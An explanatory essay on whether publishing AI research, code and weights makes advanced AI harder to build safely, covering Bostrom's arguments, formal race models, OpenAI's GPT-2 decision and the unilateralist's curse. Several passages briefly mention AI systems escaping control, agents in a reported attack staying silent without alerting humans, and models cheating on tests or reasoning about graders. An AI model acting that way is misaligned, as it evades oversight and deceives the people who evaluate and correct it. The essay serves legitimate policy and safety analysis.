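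## Does openness make it harder to build advanced AI safely?

Bostrom thinks openness could make the control problem harder, mainly because it could shorten the lead that a careful company needs in order to pause. By openness he mostly means publishing code, algorithms and results as promptly as possible. He thinks this may make AI arrive sooner, leave competitors closer together when it does, and allow more outsiders to help make it safe.

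### Arriving sooner

Bostrom thinks a laboratory that chooses to publish more of its research probably speeds up AI progress, because other researchers can build on its ideas instead of rediscovering them. A rule requiring every company to publish might not have this effect, since companies may invest less in ideas they can't keep to themselves.

Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Openness may also speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety researchers tend to share their work anyway. But if people could control a superintelligence that arrived sooner, it might save lives and prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. Bostrom gives all of this little weight because he expects a bit more openness to change the arrival date only modestly.

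The claim that openness has only a modest effect on AI progress was easier to believe in 2017, when the leading companies published much of their research. In 2026, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's faster progress because it thought the details could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, publishing those details would have more than a modest effect.

### Losing the option to pause

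Bostrom considers the race between developers much more important. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

Suppose a company has a working AI but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If the company is twelve months ahead of its rivals, it can finish this work and still be in front. If it is only two months ahead, a rival will catch up with four months of the work left, and may skip the work itself. The length of the lead matters most if the control method depends on details of the finished system, because then nobody can do the work in advance.

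A single careless rival is enough to create the danger. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a larger group is still more likely to include someone reckless and less likely to reach an agreement.

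A close race also rules out safety measures that make an AI less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company far ahead could use the slower AI while it looked for a better method or negotiated a global agreement, but a company two months ahead would lose its lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very small handicap of this kind.

### Help from outsiders

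Secrecy stops outside experts from making an AI system safer, but also from making it more capable, so its overall effect depends on which of the two would gain more from their help. Bostrom suggests two reasons why it might be safety. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they soon find out when a system can't do something, whereas an unsafe system may work well until it causes a disaster. Outsiders are also more likely than developers to be working for the public good, and safety benefits everyone.

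The point about motives reverses for an unusually altruistic developer, since less conscientious outsiders could dilute its focus on safety. Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are unusually altruistic.

Published weights have helped safety researchers in roughly the way he hoped. For example, the experiments on hidden behaviors and on cheating with permission both used Meta's Llama. But some research needs more than companies usually release, such as the versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during training. An embedded evaluator can see these versions without every competitor seeing them, so a company can get much of the benefit to safety research without publishing anything.

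### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Some people hope that openness will produce many AI systems of similar ability, so that if one escapes control, the others can contain it. Bostrom finds this "quite problematic". Many AIs could all act against human interests, just as the existence of many competing humans did not save other human-like species from extinction. The AIs could also fail by interacting unexpectedly, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market.

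Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because developers would build on the same code. Suppose three AIs each have a 10% chance of escaping control. The chance that all three escape is only 0.1% if their designs are unrelated, but could be 10% if they share the same flaw. Even unrelated designs help only if the AIs still under control can stop any that escape. Otherwise, having three AIs instead of one raises the chance of an escape from 10% to 27%.

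The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the worry about similar AIs, because even the agents that declined to join in didn't alert a human. These agents came from one company, so the attack is weaker evidence of how AIs from competing developers would behave.

Bostrom describes one way a balance of power between AIs might work. Different developers give their AIs different goals, no AI can seize control alone or in a coalition, and the AIs compete to offer people good deals, much as companies do. But companies behave partly because a state enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to govern the AIs, he thinks people might end up like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, hoping for protection from whichever strong power won. And if a balance between AIs did improve safety, a single developer could build several and make sure they were evenly matched.

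### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

Since a developer can share some things and not others, Bostrom judges them separately.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, probably harmful in the final stages | Spreads useful technology, but later removes the leader's room to slow down |
| Data | Similar to science and code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
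| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favors projects whose goals many people share |

His judgement on publishing science and code depends on how far off superintelligence is. If it is far off, anything a laboratory publishes now will have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it doesn't make that stage more competitive. A developer could therefore publish openly at first and stop later. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would say it is already time to stop publishing.

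Planning to close later undermines one advantage of openness, though. Openness could serve as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and competitors who believe they will benefit even if they lose have less reason to cut corners to win. But nobody can rely on a promise that the developer plans to drop at the critical moment. A developer that starts closed doesn't have quite the same problem, because it can open up later, whereas an open developer can't take back what it has published.

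*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an early reply, distinguished further between kinds of technical information. Krakovna thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because turning a paper into a working system is hard. She also suggested publishing the part of the code that states an AI's objective but not the part that pursues it, so that the public could check the objective against its own values. That would help less with today's models. Developers could publish the rule used to score a model's answers in training, but a model can learn to score well without adopting the aim behind the rule.

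### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical version of the claim that closer races are more dangerous. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

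A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who succeeds when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things change:

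- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, because its own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The gain is ε × *s* × *e*/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/*n*.

No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which gives

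*s* = µ ÷ (*n* × *e*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. An extra team makes everyone less careful because each team is now less likely to win, so it is less likely to pay for the risks it takes.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

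If every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader can stop it from trying only by keeping its own safety level at or below Δ/*e*. Knowing that they are nearly level therefore leads teams to take enormous risks. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.1 accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

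The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

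Ignorance is safest in every row. Learning about rivals, as opposed to learning about oneself, makes no difference in the first two rows, raises the risk in the third and lowers it in the fourth. Knowing rivals' capabilities therefore does not always add to the risk.

It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) presents a two-country version in which luck also affects who wins. Countries still cut corners when they learn they are nearly level, but they compete less when they learn they are far apart. They find that publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than having each country know only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. They quote Albert Einstein, who encouraged the American atomic bomb project for fear of a German one and later said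 he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that constantly adjust their speed, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing no longer makes sense for either firm, and the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At levels of danger in between, they may race or pause. Pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for longer, because one can build a bigger secret lead before the other reacts.

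Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms deciding when to stop for good. A firm that sees straight away that its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. If detection is too slow, both may continue until disaster strikes. But faster detection doesn't always help. When firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

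These results support openness about capabilities more strongly than Bostrom's "mixed" verdict does, at least among companies that would rather stop together than race. Some company leaders have expressed that preference. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed.

### What the model implies about shared code

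Armstrong and colleagues model what teams know about one another's capabilities, so none of this is directly about publishing code. A company can reveal that its AI passes a test without revealing how it built the AI.

Shared code could still change the other quantities in their formula. More teams could compete, which raises *n*. The teams' abilities would be more alike, which lowers µ. But sharing could also build trust, which lowers enmity, *e*, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to do this. Suppose openness turns a race between two teams into one between five and halves µ from 1 to 0.5. If enmity stays at its maximum of 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If openness also reduced enmity to 0.2, safety would return to 0.5. The effect of openness on safety then depends on how much sharing code reduces enmity, which nobody has measured.

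More recent models support the other two effects. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms with more similar technology are more likely to rush out unsafe products, although a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes.

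All these results depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the 2013 paper, questioned that trade-off. Companies may need some kinds of safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, just to make their AI useful, so a race gives them no reason to neglect it. But a race does discourage work that customers won't notice, such as spending six months checking whether a model that seems helpful has hidden aims.

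### Do companies with small leads slow down?

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports.

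This is very close to what Bostrom predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI did both delay training runs later in the year, so a small lead evidently doesn't rule out every delay. But both delays came after alarming incidents, and Anthropic's six-week delay was short compared with the six months in Bostrom's example.

Openness didn't create the race between AI companies. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, yet they are within a few months of one another, because staff change jobs, rivals can learn from a model's outputs, and several companies can afford enormous numbers of chips. More openness could still tighten the race further.

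An experiment offers a little evidence about how people behave in races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or take a risk to move one and a half steps and earn more. Players were more likely to take the risk if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers hadn't planned either comparison. Also, an accident in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

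If people do behave this way, helping a laggard catch up makes the leader less secure, and so less careful, but it also makes the laggard less desperate. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, work out which effect is larger in a race between two countries. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the race is safer when the laggard stays behind. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, helping it catch up reduces the risk, because it would otherwise gamble on an unsafe system. Someone who regards China as a capable and determined rival could use this result to argue for sharing technology with it, although few people with that view make this argument.

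### When computing power is scarce

Shared code doesn't help much if a developer can't afford to use it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. But it says a few companies still dominate the market because entering it costs so much. Bostrom allowed for this when he named computing power as one difference that would remain between developers.

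Suppose a leading company publishes everything it knows and then goes closed, and a rival has a quarter of its computing power. If quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, a common kind of assumption in economic models of AI, the rival works half as fast. After a year, it is six months of the leader's work behind and needs another twelve months to reach the leader's current position. The leader could stop for the six months that Bostrom's control work requires and still be ahead. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, the two would be level from the start, and the leader couldn't stop without falling behind.

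Publishing code affects the race most when a few rivals have plenty of chips and lack only the ideas. Sharing it with thousands of small companies and universities does much less to stop a leader from pausing, but a company can't publish code for them without also giving it to its strongest competitors.

A rival that downloads published weights doesn't have to repeat the expensive training and can use its own chips to develop the model further. Bostrom's point about computing power is therefore less reassuring for weights than for code, though running and improving a large model still takes many chips.

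### The case for sharing everything

Critics of the race argument can reply that companies race to get ahead, and that nobody can get ahead if everybody shares everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this argument for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

When laboratories keep their findings private, each has two reasons to go too fast. Building advanced AI early improves its chance of winning customers from the others, and each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin them all. If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, both reasons disappear. Extra research by one laboratory then moves all of them forward together, so it gains no advantage over the others. Because the benefit of arriving sooner is shared in the same way as the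 danger, each laboratory weighs the two as the industry as a whole would.

| Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three publish everything at once | 69 months | 6% |

The percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and at the slow pace in the last row, laboratories would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable, which is hard to imagine. But the reasoning doesn't depend on those exact numbers, and it does answer Bostrom, because a company loses nothing by pausing if everyone is equally advanced and certain to stay that way.

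Openness could end the race only if every developer took part. Bostrom asks what happens when some developers become somewhat more open. A company that publishes while its rivals don't gives them its lead, so partial openness could make the race worse. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that laboratories would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever the others published. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, so every laboratory would be tempted to hold something back.

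To check that nobody was doing so, governments would need the same kind of access inside companies as they would to enforce a speed limit. Complete openness would also give the latest methods to anyone with enough chips. The model includes only laboratories that want to avoid a catastrophe.

A leader could instead share its discoveries in exchange for a concession. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, describes a deal in which the leader in a race gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't building bombs. Such a deal can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side would lose by breaking it. But a company that has already published its best ideas has little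 left to offer the laggard.

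## Should AI research be published?

When it launched as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Like its main rivals, it now keeps secret most of what it knows about training its best models.

Publishing an idea is different from releasing a finished model, because readers still need chips, data and skill to turn it into a working system. But a good idea can stay useful for decades, whereas a model goes out of date within a year or two.

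### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's founders never planned to publish everything. Three weeks before the launch, Sam Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But in public, the founders emphasised sharing. When an interviewer asked whether sharing would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor.

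Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch, worries more about Dr. Amoral than Dr. Evil. It imagines a race between Dr. Amoral and Dr. Good. Dr. Good will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he works faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can therefore win only with a head start. If he publishes his design before he has made it safe, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the pace of development depends on whoever is least careful.

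Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because the main danger then is one group monopolising it. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's in about a month. He also doubted that openness would protect people from a company more powerful than the government. A company could become that powerful only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, which is also when publishing the design is most dangerous.

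The story makes copying look easier than it is, because few organisations have enough chips to use the plans. But those few include the companies already racing one another.

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent the essay to Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, warning him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, conceded much of Alexander's argument. He wrote that openness would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He added that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to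 not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term, and Musk replied "Yup" to his email.

After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk never thought its mission required open-sourcing advanced AI. The email supports that claim, and it also shows that within a month of OpenAI's launch, its leaders privately regarded openness as temporary and partly as a way to hire people.

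The public learned gradually that OpenAI expected to withhold some of its work. On an early web page, OpenAI said that it would not keep information private "for private benefit" but expected to create formal processes for withholding technology that raised safety concerns. In its 2018 charter, it said that it still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

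By March 2023, OpenAI was citing competition as well as safety as a reason to withhold details about its models. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method on both grounds. Either reason could explain the omissions, so outsiders can't tell how much was withheld for their protection.

### What happened with GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a major model, GPT-2, on safety grounds for the first time. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent text, though it often took a few tries. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a paper and a much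 smaller model, but not the full model, the training code or the data.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger versions in May and August, gave some partners early access to the biggest ones, and published the full model in November.

By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two master's students at Brown University had published their version to show that withholding the model was futile. Others followed OpenAI's example for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists Hugging Face and a team at the University of Washington among those that withheld their larger models.

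The feared surge in fake text did not happen that year. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that the company couldn't know of every threat. Its partners did find that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one before. OpenAI treated the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is flawed because a company can make every increase look small by releasing a model in enough stages.

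OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, and warned that this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million articles, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 9,500 articles by GPT-2 and 49,500 by humans, so 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked, though the replications suggest that it prevented little. The simplest explanation for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable, so the episode is a poor reason to ignore warnings about better models.

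Secrecy also made the warning hard to assess. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. It objected to a company hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

For anyone worried mainly about superintelligence, OpenAI withheld the wrong thing when it held back GPT-2's weights. OpenAI explained in its announcement that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the weights and data, and that the team expected further gains from more of both. Other researchers had suggested the same, so the idea might not have stayed secret for long anyway. But companies spent the next several years acting on it, and it did far more to bring powerful AI closer than GPT-2's weights did.

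### When publishing helps defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits for a fix, and then publishes. OpenAI called its own policy "responsible disclosure". One of the Brown students objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce first criticised the delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said such models were dangerous and should be published for that reason, so that researchers could prepare defences.

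Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether the comparison with software holds. They consider only whether publishing makes deliberate misuse more or less harmful, and leave out its other benefits, such as economic growth. The answer depends on three questions:

- **Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. If so, publishing adds little to the danger. The same applies to defenders, who gain little from a paper that tells them what they already know.
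- **Can each side use it?** Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of experience. Knowledge meant for one side may also help the other. For example, an attacker can use a published detector to practise evading it.
- **Does a defence exist?** Even if it does, people have to be able to afford it and put it in place.

Publishing therefore gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Suppose 100 groups might misuse a method. Ten would discover it themselves and 60 couldn't follow the paper, so publishing it enables the other 30. If the researchers also release working code that 40 of the 60 can run, they enable 70.

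Shevlane and Dafoe's examples show how much the defence varies between fields:

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do |
| --- | --- |
| A flaw in a program | Write a fix, often within weeks, and send it out automatically |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the system, one building at a time |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Try to develop a vaccine, which may be very difficult, as with HIV |
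| How to enrich uranium | Very little, because no adequate defence against nuclear weapons exists |
| How to imitate someone's voice | Persuade people not to trust a familiar voice on the telephone |

The last row gives the reason they expect AI to differ from software. AI can do things that normally require a person, so it can exploit the ways people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful habit, and a software update can't remove it.

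Detecting the fake voice might not help much either. To use a detector, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real people. Developers can also train an AI to get past a detector. Defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, so they are more likely than most attackers to make a discovery without needing to read about it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this will happen more often than in computer security.

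Their argument applies better to fake voices than to hacking, which has since become one of the main fears about AI. If a new method helps AI find flaws in software, defenders who get it early enough can use it to find and fix the same flaws. But hackers also exploit people's carelessness, as the July agents did when they used exposed credentials, and better code doesn't prevent that.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their questions also apply to accidents, with careless developers in place of attackers. If a researcher found a training method that brought superintelligence closer, the leading companies might discover it within months anyway, and few others have enough chips to use it, so keeping it secret might not delay anyone for long. But the defence against accidents would be a solution to the control problem, which nobody has, so publishing the method would help careless developers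 without giving anyone a way to make their systems safe.

### One publisher is enough

A laboratory that keeps a dangerous result secret can't stop another laboratory from publishing it. Suppose five groups independently make the same harmful discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is

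1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

Suppose ten well-meaning groups each discover a result that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any member of a group can act alone and the members disagree about whether the action would do good.

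Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether this did more harm than good. They are more certain that Thomas Austin, a landowner, did more harm than good when he imported a few rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have imported rabbits, but it took only one person who thought they would do little harm.

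Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. If the five groups published only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. When the groups can't vote, because they don't know who else has made the discovery or can't discuss it without revealing it, each can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, the true benefits and the errors in judging them both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two possible actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

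The 41% figure applies if the groups' mistakes are unrelated. If they all made the same mistake, the chance would be only 10%. AI laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so the real figure is probably in between.

Caution also suppresses good results. Suppose a result is harmless and useful, but each of five laboratories has only a 40% chance of recognising this. The chance that it gets published is 92% if any laboratory can publish alone, but 32% if a majority has to agree. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general, and complains that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

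For most research, that is a good defence of letting people publish as they please. It is weaker when the harm could be catastrophic, because a laboratory that wrongly keeps a result secret can still publish it later, but it can't undo a publication.

Holding back can keep a result secret, although researchers often say that there is no point because someone else will publish soon. In the example, a group that stays silent has a 34% chance of seeing one of the other four publish, so the result stays secret about two times in three. If all five groups act on the belief that someone else will publish, the result will certainly come out. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers leave this excuse out of the decision and ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow.

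### Safety research

The case for publishing is stronger for safety research, which Bostrom would share so long as it doesn't reveal too much else. If only one company knows how to control an AI, everyone is still in danger from the other companies' AIs. Amodei says this was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. He hoped for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies would adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published and feel pressure to match its practices.

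Critics can also find faults in a published method. After Anthropic described inoculation prompting, for example, other researchers found that it sometimes hid bad behavior instead of preventing it. A company that had kept the method secret might have relied on it without learning this. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for early alignment work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, partly so that other researchers can criticize the work.

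But safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained a model with 1.3 billion weights this way, and that people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain why this happens. People who rate answers prefer clever ones, so training a model on their preferences partly trains it to be clever. Training for truthfulness has the same problem. A model can make fewer false statements because it has learned more facts, which is a gain in capability, or because it is more honest about the gaps in its knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities" and suggest avoiding them by working on honesty directly, or by modelling lasting human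 values instead of preferences about everyday tasks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also propose measuring the overlap by testing how much a method improves safety and whether it also raises scores on ordinary tasks. Their example is image-recognition software that should notice when a picture is unlike anything it has learned. Models that recognise ordinary pictures better also tend to be better at this, so a new method counts as progress on safety only if it beats what the model's accuracy would predict, which they show some methods do.

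*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, applied a similar idea to dozens of models. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore appear to be making progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. The paper measured how far safety tests overlap with capability tests. It doesn't show how much publishing a safety method speeds up AI, which would require knowing how fast AI would have progressed without the publication.

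The proposed check might even have missed the most important case. In OpenAI's 2022 work, human feedback slightly lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, a drop the researchers called an "alignment tax". Those scores would have made the method look safe to publish, but it later made chatbots easier to sell.

Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study the dangers properly. Amodei's view that 2023's models were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment partly supports this. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems can be studied without more capable models, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. That is a good reason for safety researchers not to work on capabilities directly, but it doesn't settle whether to publish a method that advances both safety and capabilities, because keeping it secret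 also leaves other companies' models less safe.

A lot of safety research doesn't pose this dilemma. A rival learns very little about building a stronger model from a report that a model cheats on tests or that a safeguard fails.

### What laboratories publish now

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Eight years later, a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the remark and the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

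*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the newspaper presented this as a way to protect Google's competitive edge. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind said researchers learned early on under the rules what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

The leading companies now divide their work roughly like this:

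| Laboratory | What it still shares | What it holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Hundreds of papers a year, including much of its work in biology | "Strategic" papers on generative AI, for six months |
| OpenAI | Alignment studies, such as its work on how o3 came to reason about graders | Most details of how it trains its frontier models |
| Anthropic | Studies of how Claude misbehaves and of training that reduces this | Details of how it speeds up its own research, including much of METR's evidence |

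Scientific results outside AI have stayed fairly open. In September 2026, DeepMind published predictions for the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, according to *Fortune*. This openness may not last. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July *Financial Times* report that Google had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work within a year. AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

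The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's research restrictions would slow AI progress (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). People who think AI is advancing too fast would see that as a benefit. Whatever Google's motive, an embargo on a new training method makes it harder for rivals to catch up. That improves safety only if Google uses the extra time to be careful, which the embargo doesn't require.

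The delay hurts outside researchers. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, they now improve about as much in six months as they used to in a year. An academic who waits that long for a paper may then study a method that the companies have already replaced. Academics also waste time rediscovering what companies know, including which approaches don't work. Shevlane and Dafoe, despite their doubts about publishing, note that openness also lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

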